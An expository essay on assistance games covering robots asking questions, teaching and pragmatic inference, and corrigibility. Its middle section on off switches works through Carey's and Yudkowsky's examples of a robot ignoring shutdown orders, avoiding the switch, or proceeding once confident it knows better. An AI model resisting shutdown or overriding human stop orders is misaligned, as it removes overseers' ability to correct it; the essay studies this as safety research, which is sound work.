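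The bonus also gives the robot no reason to stop asking. It can always ask whether θ lies in the upper or lower half of the remaining range, and each answer supplies another bit. If the bonus per bit exceeds the reward lost by asking a question, the robot should keep asking forever and never make anything. A smaller bonus prevents that, but the robot will still ask questions that are worth somewhat less than the reward lost by asking them. The questions take up the human's time and she gets none of the bonus, so the two players no longer have the same reward, as an assistance game requires.

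### Teaching instead of asking

If we restore the human's demonstration and she acts as an expert, making two paperclips, the robot learns that θ is above ½. Asking which item she prefers would have taught it the same thing, so a full answer is now worth only 0.28, down from 17.78. The same holds if she makes two staples.

If she is teaching, she makes two paperclips only when θ is above 51/92. The robot's best output is then 90 paperclips, except in the narrow range between 51/92 and 5/9, so a full answer is worth only about 0.00015. If she makes one of each, a full answer is worth nothing.

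The human also gains nothing by teaching if the robot is going to ask for θ after the demonstration, because its later behaviour will be the same whatever she demonstrates. At θ = 0.49 she should make the two staples she slightly prefers and wait for the question. Teaching and asking can therefore substitute for each other, and the players should use whichever gives up less reward.

In this game, teaching is almost always the better choice. The team earns 69.27 on average when the human teaches. When the human gives an expert demonstration and then fully answers the robot's question, the team averages 69.28 minus the penalty for asking. Asking is therefore better only if the penalty is less than about 0.006.

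In other cases, the robot can learn more by asking than by watching. In the dissertation's grid game, the robot couldn't learn whether the human liked lava from any route she took, because it interpreted all the good routes the same way. By asking one question about lava, it could learn which map to choose. A demonstration can also make a question worth asking, since a robot may have no reason to wonder about the button with the steam symbol until it sees someone press it.

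The 2016 experiment provides no evidence for any of this, because its robot only watches. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues allow the robot to act while it learns in an apprenticeship game, but their paperclip game ignores its action in that phase, and they never tested a robot that could ask. The calculations above use their payoffs and add the option to ask. Evidence of asking has to come from other work, such as *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, in which networks developed their own questions during training.

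### Asking as part of the job

So far the robot has asked first and worked afterwards. *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*, a 2020 paper by Rohin Shah and others, is about what the robot gains by mixing the two. Shah explained the argument on the podcast TalkRL.

Shah compares two designs. In *reward learning*, one module works out what the person wants and passes its estimate, which may include uncertainty, to another module that acts on it. In *assistance*, a single module does both jobs, like the robot in an assistance game. He is comparing how the finished systems reason, and notes that a designer could train either kind with human feedback.

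Shah says assistance is equivalent to reward learning when all the communication comes before any of the action. He describes three benefits of assistance that appear when communication and action can overlap.

The robot can plan around answers it doesn't have yet. Suppose it has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office and can't be reached. It doesn't know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry, and a guess will probably be wrong, but the crust is the same for all three. An assistive robot can make the crust, wait for Alice to come home, ask her about the filling and finish the pie. If the crust takes an hour and she is an hour away, the pie is ready an hour sooner than if the robot waited for her answer before starting. A reward learner can't form this plan because the module that does the baking can't ask Alice questions.

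The robot can also leave out questions that are unlikely to matter. Shah imagines a household robot that tries to learn its owner's whole reward function when she first switches it on. It asks when she likes to eat dinner, which is reasonable, but also what colour she would paint her house and where she would want to hide if aliens arrived from Mars. All three questions are about her reward function. To see that the last one is a waste of her time, the robot has to predict which situations will arise and what it will do in them. In the two-module design, that knowledge belongs to the module that acts.

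In this example, the value of information gives the robot two reasons not to ask now. If the answer would be worth v in an invasion and the chance of an invasion is p, asking now is worth at most p · v, which is tiny. If the robot could still ask once the Martians were on their way, asking now would gain it nothing extra, however large v was. A robot may therefore put off a worthwhile question, unless the human might be out of reach when it needs the answer.

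Finally, the robot can learn from what the human does anyway. In Shah's example, the robot starts by putting dirty dishes in the dishwasher, which is useful whatever the human is planning. Meanwhile, the human collects ingredients for a pie, and the robot notices and gets out the mixing bowl and the egg beater without having to ask. A reward learner could help with the next pie after watching the human bake an entire one, but an assistive robot can help with the first, provided it knows enough about kitchens to guess what the ingredients are for.

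A robot can have evidence about what people want before it interacts with them. Shah, in *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*, has a robot infer these preferences from the state in which people have left their surroundings. An unbroken vase on a table, for example, suggests that people have been taking care not to knock it over. The method is particularly good at finding things that should stay as they are, which people are likely to forget to mention. But a robot that relied only on this inference would tend to leave everything alone, since the inferred reward strongly favours the present state. Shah suggests using the inference as a prior and updating it through interaction. The robot could then ask mainly about preferences it can't infer from its surroundings.

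Alternating between the modules, with ten steps of learning, ten of acting and so on, doesn't work. Shah and his co-authors reached this conclusion after considering the idea because people kept suggesting it. The modules still don't share information, so the acting module can't plan for an answer it will get later, and the asking module can't predict which answers will be useful.

Shah says in the TalkRL interview that the paper is about whether the best possible agent for its mathematical formulation behaves as people would want, leaving aside how to build one. The pie and Martian examples therefore show what a good assistant would do, but not that any practical algorithm will find the plan.

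### When the robot is wrong and has nothing to ask

A robot may stop asking because it knows enough, or because it wrongly believes it does. The formula gives the same result in both cases because it uses the robot's own probabilities.

Suppose the robot in the paperclip game is certain that θ is more than 0.6. For every such θ, 90 paperclips are its best output, so no answer it considers possible would change its choice, and it gains nothing by asking. If θ is really 0.2, it makes paperclips worth 18 when it could have made staples worth 72. The human couldn't correct this by volunteering the true value, because the robot gives 0.2 a probability of zero.

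A small doubt helps if the robot trusts the answer. Suppose it assigns 99.9 per cent probability to values spread evenly between 0.6 and 1, and 0.1 per cent to values spread evenly between 0 and ½. Asking which item she prefers is now worth 0.045. If the inconvenience of asking is less than that, the robot will ask and find out that it was wrong.

Now suppose the robot also thinks that she answers such questions wrongly once in a hundred times. If she says "staples", its probability that θ is below ½ rises from 0.1 per cent to about 9 per cent, but its mean for θ is still 0.75, so it treats her answer as a likely slip and makes paperclips. A single question is again worthless, even if asking carries no penalty. Two answers of "staples" would raise the probability to about 91 per cent and make the robot switch to staples, provided it treats her slips as independent. A robot that considers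 only one question at a time would see no benefit in asking the first.

Far milder errors can do harm if the human can't speak, as with the literal robot that completes the wrong shape in the block game. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac trace that failure to a ceiling on what a demonstration can show. Suppose k first moves are equally good for her goal and m are equally good for the rival goal, and every move that is good for hers is also good for the rival. Even if the robot takes her for a perfect expert, one such move raises its belief in her goal from b only to

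m·b / (m·b + k·(1 − b)).

In their example k is 1 and m is 2. If k and m are equal, the move teaches the robot nothing.

Asking a question would let the robot get past the ceiling. Suppose a robot starts with a belief of 0.2 in her goal and sees her put a block at the side. Its belief rises to ⅓, so it thinks there is a ⅔ chance that the last block belongs on top. A correct block scores 1 and a wrong one −1, so it expects to score ⅔ − ⅓ = ⅓ by putting the block there. A clear answer would let it score 1 for certain, so given its beliefs, the answer is worth 1 − ⅓ = ⅔. The robot is badly mistaken, but it has a reason to ask because it is still uncertain, unlike the robot that was certain about θ.

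### Orders to stop

An order to stop is in effect an answer to a question the robot didn't ask. This is how assistance games came into the discussion of *corrigibility*. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) uses a definition from 2015, under which a system is corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it, shut it down or change its preferences, even though a rational agent would have reasons to resist. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists three ways to counter that resistance. Designers can make the agent uncertain about the reward, as in assistance games, make it indifferent to being switched off, or have it act as though that will never happen.

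Suppose a robot has a plan that is worth either +10 or −10 to the human. She can tell which, but is wrong one time in twenty. If the robot gives the plan a 60 per cent chance of being good, it expects 2 from going ahead and 5.5 from letting her decide. It therefore has a reason to leave her the off switch, because it can learn about the plan from her choice.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a programming error can remove that reason. In its games, the human recommends an action at each step and the robot decides whether to follow it. A hidden parameter θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A safe action is worth 1. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ, which is 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. In nine cases out of ten, the robot has this reward function. In the tenth, a sign error changes the risky action's reward to 2 + 52θ.

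The faulty robot is as uncertain about θ as the sound one, and its prior over θ is correct. But it values the risky action at 2 or 54, both more than 1, so it takes that action whatever it believes about θ and whatever the human recommends. An answer about θ would therefore be worth nothing to it, though it would be worth 0.5 to the sound robot. There is a 5 per cent probability that the sign is wrong and θ is 1, and the resulting loss of 50 lowers the average by 2.5. No policy of the human's can earn more than 2 in this game, so the average is negative whatever she does.

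Carey then adds an off switch and tries several ways of making it work:

| Change to the robot | What the faulty robot does when the human wants to stop it | Average reward with the human's best policy |
|---|---|---|
| None: it chooses whether to obey | Ignores the order | Negative |
| Fixed code makes it obey | Shuts down | 0.9 |
| Fixed code, but it can avoid the state where the switch works | Avoids that state | Negative |
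| Large reward for shutting down | Shuts down, and so does the sound robot | 0 |
| Shutting down pays what carrying on would; avoiding the switch costs slightly more | Shuts down | Positive |
| The same, but avoiding the switch pays slightly more | Avoids the switch | Negative |

The last two rows use a simple form of the indifference approach. Its success depends on whether the robot would lose or gain a trivial amount by bypassing the switch. A designer can't count on a loss, because the switch's parts might be useful for something else.

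He also considers a proposal from Milli and others, in which the robot obeys for a while, checks whether its model predicts the human's recommendations, and acts on its own only if it does. This can catch a wrong model of her goals, but it fails if the model treats a good action and a bad one as the same. Each time she recommends the good one, the robot counts its prediction as correct, so it judges its model perfectly accurate, stops obeying, and takes the bad action from then on.

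Like the paperclip theorem, these are existence results. Carey chose the numbers, and if the worst outcome in the first game were −20 instead of −50, with the same odds, the average would be positive. But the faulty robot's refusal doesn't depend on the size of the loss, and Carey notes that a wrong prior can cause the same problem as a wrong sign. His games are consistent with the theory's theorem, which says that a robot with the correct posterior over θ does no harm on average when it departs from the human's instructions. The faulty robot's posterior is wrong, so the theorem doesn't cover it. Carey objects that an off switch is meant for cases where something else has failed, so it shouldn't depend on everything else being right.

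### The fully updated robot

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which supported Carey's research, has made a related objection that does not depend on a sign error. He calls it the problem of fully updated deference. A robot that is uncertain about its goal defers to people because it expects to learn from them. Once it has learned everything it can, it still assigns probabilities to different goals, but it gains nothing more by deferring. It will maximise the probability-weighted average of those goals, and it has a reason to resist if people try to stop it.

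The robot with the risky plan leaves the decision to the human as long as its probability that the plan is good is below 95 per cent, which is how often she is right. Suppose it studies her until that probability reaches 99 per cent. The expected value of going ahead is now 9.8, compared with 9.4 for letting her decide. Even if she tells it to stop, it goes ahead, because her objection lowers the probability only to about 84 per cent. A capable robot might also be able to study her without leaving her in control of the switch, so the value of learning about her need not give it a reason to obey.

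But if the robot's prior and its model of the human are right, then at 99 per cent it is more reliable than she is, and she is better off on average if it ignores her mistakes. This is the theorem that Carey discusses. A robot that still let her cancel good plans one time in twenty would serve her less well on average. According to the theory, then, the robot stops deferring at the right moment, for the same reason that it stops asking about θ when the answer would no longer be useful.

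That is a good answer if the robot's model is right, but it gives no protection if the model is wrong. In both cases the robot reaches 99 per cent confidence and assigns no value to her order, so its own calculations can't distinguish a right model from a wrong one. The people who want to use the switch are likely to be those who suspect the model is wrong.

A broader prior helps because it gives the true goal some probability, which evidence can then raise. But in the example of the human who answers wrongly one time in a hundred, a probability of 0.1 per cent was too small for a single answer to matter. Dropping the assumption that θ stays the same may also help. If the robot expects her wishes to change, its knowledge goes out of date and questions regain some value. Whether they regain enough depends on how much change the robot expects, which the designer again has to get right.

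Carey wants the off switch to depend as little as possible on the robot having the right reward function, prior or set of actions. He proposes a small module, simple enough to verify rigorously, that watches for shutdown commands and can override the rest of the system. Even if those other parts are wrong, the robot should have no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module, and some small incentive to keep it. He thinks it quite feasible to describe such a system within the framework of assistance games, though he doesn't construct one. The robot asks questions because it shares the human's reward, without needing a separate objective for asking, but the designer would have to add a shutdown module of this kind.

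## How a robot should read actions that are meant to teach

A literal robot interprets every human action as an expert demonstration. This is a mistake once the human starts to teach, because she chooses some actions for what the robot will infer from them. The mistake did no harm in the paperclip game, but in other games the robot can do better by taking her teaching into account. Her best action may then change, because the robot interprets it differently. The robot can adjust to that change too, and she can anticipate the adjustment.

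Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, describe this regress as an infinite hierarchy of beliefs. The robot has a belief about her goal, she has a belief about the robot's belief, the robot has a belief about that belief, and so on. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues avoided the regress by imagining a coordinator who chooses both policies at once, but that assumes two rational players who settle their policies before the game starts. Someone who has just unpacked a household robot hasn't done this, so Fisac and colleagues turned to a theory of how people teach one another.

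### A teacher and a learner who reason about each other

The theory comes from Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*. A teacher knows which hypothesis h is true and shows the learner some data d, such as a pair of examples. The learner knows that she chose them to be helpful. Two equations describe them:

P_teacher(d | h) ∝ P_learner(h | d)^α

P_learner(h | d) ∝ P_teacher(d | h) · P(h)

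In the first equation, the teacher favours examples that would leave the learner confident in the right hypothesis, and α measures how strongly she favours them. At α = 0 she picks at random among the true examples, and as α grows she comes closer to picking only the best ones. The second equation is Bayes' rule, where P(h) is the learner's prior.

Each equation needs the result of the other. This regress never ends, but we can look for a teacher and a learner who satisfy both equations at once. Such a pair is called a *fixed point*. If we work out the best learner for this teacher, and then the best teacher for that learner, we get the same pair back. One way to find a fixed point is to start with a teacher who picks at random, work out the learner, then the teacher, and repeat until nothing changes.

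Shafto and colleagues illustrate this with a small game played on a line of three squares. The hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of one, two or three squares. The teacher picks two squares and reveals whether each is inside the stretch. There are six possible stretches, and the teacher can give three truthful examples of each.

If the stretch covers the whole line, the teacher should reveal that both ends are inside, because no other stretch fits. If she revealed that the left and middle squares are inside, the learner would give the whole line only a 50 per cent chance, since the stretch might end at the middle square. With α at 1, one round of reasoning makes her pick the two ends half the time, up from a third when she picks at random.

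The regress matters more for the example "left end inside, right end outside". It fits both the left square alone and the left two squares, so a learner who expects random examples gives each a probability of 0.5. But a teacher who meant the left square alone could have chosen either of two clearer examples, while one who meant the left two squares had no clearer example to choose, so the learner should lean towards two squares. The first round of reasoning raises the probability of two squares to 0.625, the second raises it to 0.69, and further rounds bring it as close to 1 as we like, even though the example alone doesn't favour either answer.

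Linguists call this kind of interpretation *pragmatic*. A listener who hears "some of the guests have left" concludes that others are still there, because a helpful speaker would have said "all" if everyone had left.

The process doesn't always end in certainty. *Optimal Cooperative Inference* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2017) works out when it does, for cases with as many examples as hypotheses and no initial preference among either. The learner can identify every hypothesis if there is exactly one way to pair each hypothesis with a different example that fits it. Suppose example 1 fits hypotheses A and B, while example 2 fits only B. The only possible pairing is 1 with A and 2 with B. In round k, a learner who sees example 1 still gives B a probability of 1/(2k), which shrinks towards zero. If both examples fit both hypotheses, there are two possible pairings and the learner stays at ½ forever,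 because reasoning about each other can only sharpen a difference that already exists between the examples. The coloured mugs were like this, since either colour could have stood for strong coffee.

People do choose and interpret examples in roughly this way. Shafto and colleagues showed 18 students rectangles and asked them to mark points that would help somebody else guess where each rectangle was. After correcting for area, 87 per cent of the points inside the rectangles were in the corners, and 97 per cent of those outside were close to the edge. Other students had to guess a rectangle from two points inside it. They drew rectangles with the points in the corners if they believed a teacher had chosen the points, but not if they had picked the points themselves.

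In another experiment, 84 people each saw three lines of different lengths and judged which other lines belonged to the same category. Earlier participants had chosen some of the sets in order to teach, and the other sets were random. For each kind of set, the experimenters told some people that a teacher had chosen it and others that it was random. People who thought a teacher had chosen the lines drew narrower conclusions, whichever kind of set they saw.

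It isn't clear that anybody works through the regress in their head. Shafto and colleagues use the fixed point to describe where people end up and leave open how they get there. Students fitted the predictions better as learners if they had played the teacher first. Given one point inside the rectangle and one outside, students who hadn't taught first did the opposite of what the model predicts for the inside point. Shafto and colleagues suggest that practice as a teacher may give people expectations they can use without doing the reasoning.

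Cognitive scientists have continued to use the model. For example, in *Teaching Recombinable Motifs Through Simple Examples*, a simulated teacher chooses bead necklaces to show which patterns a village likes, and prefers necklaces that fit few other sets of patterns.

All of these teachers were told to teach and had no other task. We need an assistance game to explain why someone with a meal to cook would take the time to teach.

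### Replacing the wish to teach with the wish for dinner

Raising a probability to the power α equals exp(α × its logarithm). Shafto's teacher is therefore a Boltzmann-rational person who values an example by the logarithm of the learner's belief in the truth. Fisac and colleagues keep the Boltzmann rule, but their human wants the team to earn as much reward as possible. She cares about the robot's belief only because a well-informed robot is a better helper.

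Their version has four equations. They let the human see the robot's action before she commits to her own, because people can usually tell what a robot is about to do once it starts to move. Her policy is

(1) π_H(a_H | s, b, a_R; θ) ∝ exp(β · Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; θ)).

As before, b is the robot's belief about the goal and β is the human's reliability. Q is the total reward the team can expect from this point on if the human takes action a_H and the robot takes action a_R in state s. Q depends on b, so the human takes the robot's belief into account when she chooses. She can't see that belief directly, so in the model she estimates it from the robot's behaviour, and her errors count as part of the noise in her choices.

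The robot updates its belief to b′ by Bayes' rule, using her policy to interpret her action:

(2) b′(θ) ∝ π_H(a_H | s, b, a_R; θ) · b(θ).

A literal robot and a pragmatic one differ only in the policy they use for the human in this equation. A literal robot would use an expert's policy, while the pragmatic robot here uses the policy from equation 1, that of a person who knows the robot is learning from her.

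The robot then chooses the action with the highest expected value:

(3) π_R(s, b) = the a_R that maximises Σ b(θ) · π_H(a_H | s, b, a_R; θ) · Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; θ).

The sum runs over her possible goals and responses. The robot chooses without noise, but it doesn't know θ, so it averages over its belief about θ. Asking a question can be the best action because Q includes the value of later steps.

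The last equation defines Q:

(4) Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; θ) = R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) + γ · E[Q(s′, b′, a_H′, π_R(s′, b′); θ)].

The first term is the reward for the current step. The second is the discounted value of all later steps, starting from the next state s′ and the robot's new belief b′, with the human's next action a_H′ chosen according to equation 1. This second term corresponds to W in the two-step calculation of an action's value. An equation that defines a value in terms of the value one step later is called a *Bellman equation*. None of the four equations contains a reward for an accurate belief, so if the human teaches, she does so because b′ affects the robot's later actions, which affect R.

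The regress remains as a circular dependency. We need b′ to find Q, her policy to find b′, and Q to find her policy. In an ordinary POMDP, the rule for updating beliefs is given in advance, but here it depends on the values we are trying to compute.

We can solve the equations by working backwards from the end of the game. The last step has no later reward, so Q is just R and she acts like an expert. In the step before that, we know how much each possible belief b′ will be worth, and we look for a policy and an interpretation that fit each other, as in the line game. We repeat this for each earlier step. Fisac and colleagues call the result a *pragmatic-pedagogic equilibrium*. There can be more than one, and finding one is still as hard as solving POMDPs in general, though later work has found faster methods.

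### When waiting means soup

The paper's example is a human and a robot working as a team in a kitchen with spinach, tomatoes and bread. Both soup and salad require chopped tomatoes and sliced, toasted bread. For soup, the team also has to purée the chopped tomatoes and leave out the spinach. For salad, it has to chop the spinach too. Both players can chop and slice, but only the robot can purée or toast. The team earns a reward only if it makes the dish the human wants, and she can't or won't tell the robot which.

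The human wants soup, but the robot starts out believing that she wants salad. In her second turn she waits. A literal robot learns too little from her waiting, because it assumes that she acts as if it already knew her goal. Someone who wanted salad, and thought the robot knew this, could also wait and leave the spinach to the robot. The robot therefore still believes that she wants salad, and they fail to make the soup.

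A pragmatic robot reasons that someone who wanted salad, and knew the robot was unsure, would add the spinach herself to make her wishes clear. The human didn't, so she probably wants soup.

In a simplified version, suppose the robot starts with a probability of 0.8 that she wants salad and 0.2 that she wants soup. It assumes that a person who wants soup will always wait. A literal robot assumes that a person who wants salad will wait half the time, so when she waits, its probability for soup rises to only 0.33. A pragmatic robot assumes that a person who wants salad will wait only one time in twenty, so its probability for soup rises to 0.83.

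The pragmatic reading also gives people a reason to behave as it predicts. If the robot interprets waiting as a request for soup, a person who wants salad does better by reaching for the spinach than by waiting.

The human in this example does the same things with either robot and gives up nothing in order to teach, so all of the improvement comes from the robot's interpretation of her actions. This works only because the robot is right about what she would have done if she had wanted salad.

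Fisac and colleagues also solved a version with four recipes, all equally likely at the start. They compared an expert human and a literal robot with a pedagogic human and a pragmatic robot. These are the probabilities that the team makes the right dish:

| Human's reliability | Expert human, literal robot | Pedagogic human, pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
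| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Fully rational | 71% | 100% |

At β = 1, the human makes so many mistakes that it hardly matters how the robot interprets her actions. At β = 2.5, a pedagogic human and a pragmatic robot do about as well as a literal robot paired with an expert who never makes a mistake.

These 2017 results are calculations with no human participants. The simulated human follows the same equation that the pragmatic robot uses to interpret her, so the robot's model of her is correct by construction. The comparison also changes both players at once, so it can't show how much of the gain comes from her teaching and how much from the way the robot reads her actions.

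The literal robot still fails 29 per cent of the time when the human is fully rational. She can't be any more reliable, so the remaining failures must come from how the two players act and interpret each other.

### One more round of reasoning

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac study these failures in their block game and find that the players may not need an endless series of rounds. They stop after four levels:

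- H0 is a human who plans as if she were working alone. She is the expert demonstrator of inverse reinforcement learning.
- R1 is a robot that takes the human for H0. It is the literal robot.
- H2 is a human who expects to be working with R1 and chooses her actions accordingly. She is pedagogic.
- R3 is a robot that takes the human for H2. It is pragmatic, and it is the one that the designer would actually build.

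R3 models the other three. At each level, the players also make the simplifying assumption that the robot will know the goal from the next step onwards. This is optimistic in most games, and I explain below when it is correct.

In the block game, the human places the third block and the robot the fourth. Call the shape *wide* if both go at the side, and *tall* if one goes at the side and the other on top. The rewards for the two moves together are:

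| Human's block, then robot's | She wants wide | She wants tall |
|---|---|---|
| Side, side | 2 | 0 |
| Side, top | 0 | 2 |
| Top, side | 0 | 2 |
| Top, top | −2 | 0 |

If a literal robot's prior probability b for the wide shape is below ⅓, it completes the tall shape whatever the human does. A block at the side raises its belief in the wide shape to at most 2b/(1 + b), which is still below ½.

The same ceiling exists with any number of goals. Let n(θ) be the number of first moves that are equally good for an expert with goal θ. If the robot expects a perfect expert and sees her take an action that suits θ, then

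new belief in θ = [b(θ) / n(θ)] / Σ [b(θ′) / n(θ′)],

where the sum covers every goal θ′ that the action would also suit. The literal robot can rule out the goals that the action doesn't suit. Among the others, the only evidence it has is the number of alternatives each goal offered. In the block game, the very first block teaches the robot nothing, because the human doesn't care where on the table the shape stands and every goal has to begin with a block somewhere.

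R3, a robot with one more round of reasoning, knows that somebody who wants tall and is trying to make herself understood will put her block on top, because nobody who wants wide would do that. If she puts it at the side instead, R3 infers that she wants wide. If she is fully rational, R3's belief in wide goes to 1 after that move, even from a prior of 0.01. R3 then puts its own block at the side, and the team earns 2.

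The rewards show which of the two players has to change. Suppose the robot's prior matches how often she wants each shape. The team then earns, on average:

| Prior for wide | Expert human, literal robot | Pedagogic human, literal robot | Pedagogic human, pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 2 |

At a prior of 0.5, an expert who wants the tall shape sometimes starts at the side, and the literal robot mistakenly completes the wide shape. If she teaches, she always starts on top, which fixes the problem without any change to the robot. At a prior of 0.2, her teaching achieves nothing until the robot learns to expect it. The improvement from 1.6 to 2 is also proportionally far larger than anything teaching could achieve in the paperclip game, where it added 0.27 to an average of 69.

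Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call R3 corrigible, meaning that she can steer it to her goal with one action, whatever it believed at the start. This is narrower than the corrigibility discussed in debates about shutdown, and it requires R3's prior for her goal to be above zero. R3 also has to be right that she is teaching, which is disputable because an ordinary expert who wants the tall shape may well start at the side too.

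### Why the imagined robot has to make mistakes

This argument has a gap. R3 assumes that somebody who wants tall will put her block on top in order to be understood, but at a prior of 0.2 R3 imagines her dealing with a literal robot. If that robot never makes a mistake, it builds the tall shape whatever she does. Either move earns her 2 if she wants tall and 0 if she wants wide, so she has no reason to prefer one, and R3 can't learn anything from her choice.

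The players could get stuck there. If the robot always completes the tall shape, she may as well choose at random, and if she chooses at random, the robot has no reason to respond to her. Each policy is a best response to the other, as with the human who always sets out the blue mug.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac break the tie by assuming that R1 sometimes picks the worse action. R1 follows the Boltzmann rule with its own parameter, which I will call β_R, so it picks the worse action less often when the difference in value between the two actions is bigger.

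After a block on top, R1 is certain that she wants tall, because an expert who wanted wide would never have put it there. A second block on top would then be a mistake, which R1 makes only 12 per cent of the time at β_R = 1. After a block at the side, R1 is less sure. With a prior of 0.2, its belief in wide is now ⅓, so it still prefers to build tall, but the difference in value is smaller and it puts its block at the side more often, 34 per cent of the time at the same β_R.

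These mistakes change what her own moves are worth:

| She wants | She puts her block | Expected reward if R1 never errs | Expected reward at β_R = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | At the side | 0 | 0.68 |
| Wide | On top | 0 | −0.24 |
| Tall | At the side | 2 | 1.32 |
| Tall | On top | 2 | 1.76 |

If she wants a wide shape, she can get it only if R1 makes a mistake, so her best move is to put her block where a mistake would complete that shape. If she wants a tall one, a mistake would spoil it, so her best move is to make R1 as certain as possible. Each goal now has its own best move, and R3 works out these moves and infers her goal from the one she makes. R3 itself doesn't make deliberate mistakes. The noise exists only in its model of R1, where it shows which move she would prefer if the robot's response were at all in doubt.

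The amount of noise matters if she isn't perfectly rational. With a prior of 0.2, we can use their formulas to calculate how reliable R3 must take her to be before a block at the side brings its belief in wide above ½:

| Reliability of the imagined R1 (β_R) | Reliability needed in the human (β) |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 165 |
| 1 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 545 |

When R1 is very reliable, it makes mistakes so rarely that the human gains almost nothing by preparing for them, and only an extremely careful human would bother. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show that the reliability she needs then grows exponentially with β_R. When R1 is almost random, it hardly responds to her, so a human who wants tall again has little reason to choose one move over the other. A moderate amount of noise works best, and the designer has to choose that amount. Any value above zero gives the right answer for a perfectly rational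 human, but for a real one the choice can determine whether the robot understands her.

A very reliable R1 is a problem only when the prior is below ⅓. Above ⅓, R1 already responds to a block at the side by adding another, so her choice makes a difference even without mistakes.

### When teaching is free

One round of reasoning leads to the best pair of policies in some games but not all. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that it does if two conditions hold. First, every goal must have its own signalling action, which is best for the pedagogic human if she has that goal but not if she has any other. Second, signalling must not reduce the team's reward, as in the zero-cost pedagogy of the cooking game.

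When each goal has its own signal, a robot that sees a fully rational human's signal knows her goal after one step, so the assumption that it will know everything from the next step onwards is correct. Signalling loses no reward, so the team earns as much as a fully informed team would, whichever goal she has. No pair of policies can do better, so this pair is optimal and therefore an equilibrium.

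A program can check both conditions by going through the goals and the two players' actions, in about the time it takes to plan for a goal the robot already knows. The block game meets both, because a person who wants tall earns the same whichever of the two blocks she places herself.

The paperclip game meets neither condition. Signalling loses the human a little reward (0.02 when θ is 0.49), so she teaches only when the robot's response matters enough to outweigh the loss. In the block game she doesn't have to make that comparison, so she would still signal even if the benefit to the robot were a thousandth as large.

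The paperclip game also has infinitely many possible values of θ and only three human actions, so most values can't have their own action. The human makes one of each item for a whole range of values, but this is harmless because the robot should make 50 of each for all of them. One round of reasoning reaches an equilibrium in this game too, so the two conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The robot only needs to learn which of its own actions to take, which can require much less information than learning θ exactly.

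Shared signals cause trouble when the goals behind them call for different responses. The robot is then still uncertain after the first step, so a method that assumes it will soon know everything is too optimistic. Such a method would also undervalue questions, because it assumes the robot will soon learn the answers anyway. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this case *split leverage* and leave it for later work, along with a multi-step version of their method.

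I suspect that most practical problems are of this kind. If every goal needs its own action, there can't be more goals than actions. In the simplified Minecraft game, no single block placement could identify the house the human wants. She would have to convey her plan through a long series of actions, each ruling out some possibilities, and the theorem doesn't cover that.

The other open problem is that people aren't fully rational. The theorem describes the limit in which the human never makes a mistake, and a robot that assumes this becomes certain of her goal after one action. If she puts a block in the wrong place by accident, the robot permanently rules out her true goal.

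A robot that allows for her mistakes stays somewhat unsure what she wants. In the block game with a prior of 0.2 and β_R at 1, a block at the side raises R3's belief in wide to 0.95 if it assumes her β is 10, to 0.71 if it assumes 5, and to only 0.31 if it assumes 1. At 0.71 it would put the last block at the side and expect to earn 0.43, while a clear answer from her would let it earn 1. So even after a good lesson, this robot should ask her if asking reduces its reward by less than 0.57.

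## How human and robot come to agree on what an action means

According to the theory, the best pair of policies often includes teaching, but a particular person and robot may not end up with that pair. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that finding the optimal pair is not the same as solving the game. Their imaginary coordinator chooses both policies before the human sees θ, and nobody can do this for a robot and its new owner. They leave to future research how two independent actors arrive at policies that are best responses to each other, though they suggest the optimal pair might help train people to teach better.

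### Two buttons, two codes

Fisac and colleagues describe a human who can press a blue or a red button, after which the robot picks up a blue or a red object. Suppose she wants each object half the time, and getting the one she wants is worth 1 and getting the other is worth 0. Pressing the blue button means she wants the blue object in the *matching* code and the red object in the *crossed* code.

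| | Robot reads the matching code | Robot reads the crossed code |
|---|---|---|
| Human uses the matching code | 1 | 0 |
| Human uses the crossed code | 0 | 1 |

Either code works perfectly if both players use it, and both codes earn the same reward, so the players have no reason to prefer one. If they use different codes, they fail every time, which is worse than if the robot had guessed. If each picks a code by tossing a coin, they succeed half the time on average, which is no better than if the robot had guessed without the buttons.

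More buttons don't help. With n buttons and n objects, there are n! codes, and two codes picked at random agree on one object on average. The robot therefore brings the right object one time in n, as often as it would by guessing.

Doubt about the code also weakens the human's reason to teach. Suppose she thinks the robot reads the matching code with probability q, where q is above ½. She expects a reward of q if she presses the matching button, and ½ if she presses nothing and the robot guesses. Pressing is worthwhile only if the effort is less than q − ½. If the effort is equivalent to losing 0.1 of reward, she would press at q = 0.9 but not at q = 0.55, even though both players still share the same reward.

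### Signals that the robot ignores

In another equilibrium, like the one with the coloured mugs, the buttons mean nothing. The robot always picks up the blue object, and the human presses buttons at random. They earn ½ on average and can do better only if both change their strategies.

This is harder to sustain if the human's ordinary, useful actions reveal something about θ. Suppose she uses the coffee scoops instead of the buttons, the scoop that matches her wishes earns r whatever the robot does, and the right brew earns another 1. If the robot ignores the scoop and always brews strong, a human who wants weak coffee still takes the small scoop, because it earns r. The robot can therefore infer from the small scoop that she wants weak coffee, and it would earn more by responding, so ignoring her is no longer a best response, however small r is.

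But usefulness alone doesn't guarantee that the players settle on the natural code. Suppose the robot reads the scoops backwards and brews weak coffee when it sees the large one. A human who wants strong coffee can take the large scoop and earn r, or take the small one and earn 1. If r is less than 1, she does better by following the backwards code. The team then earns 1 each time instead of 1 + r, and neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

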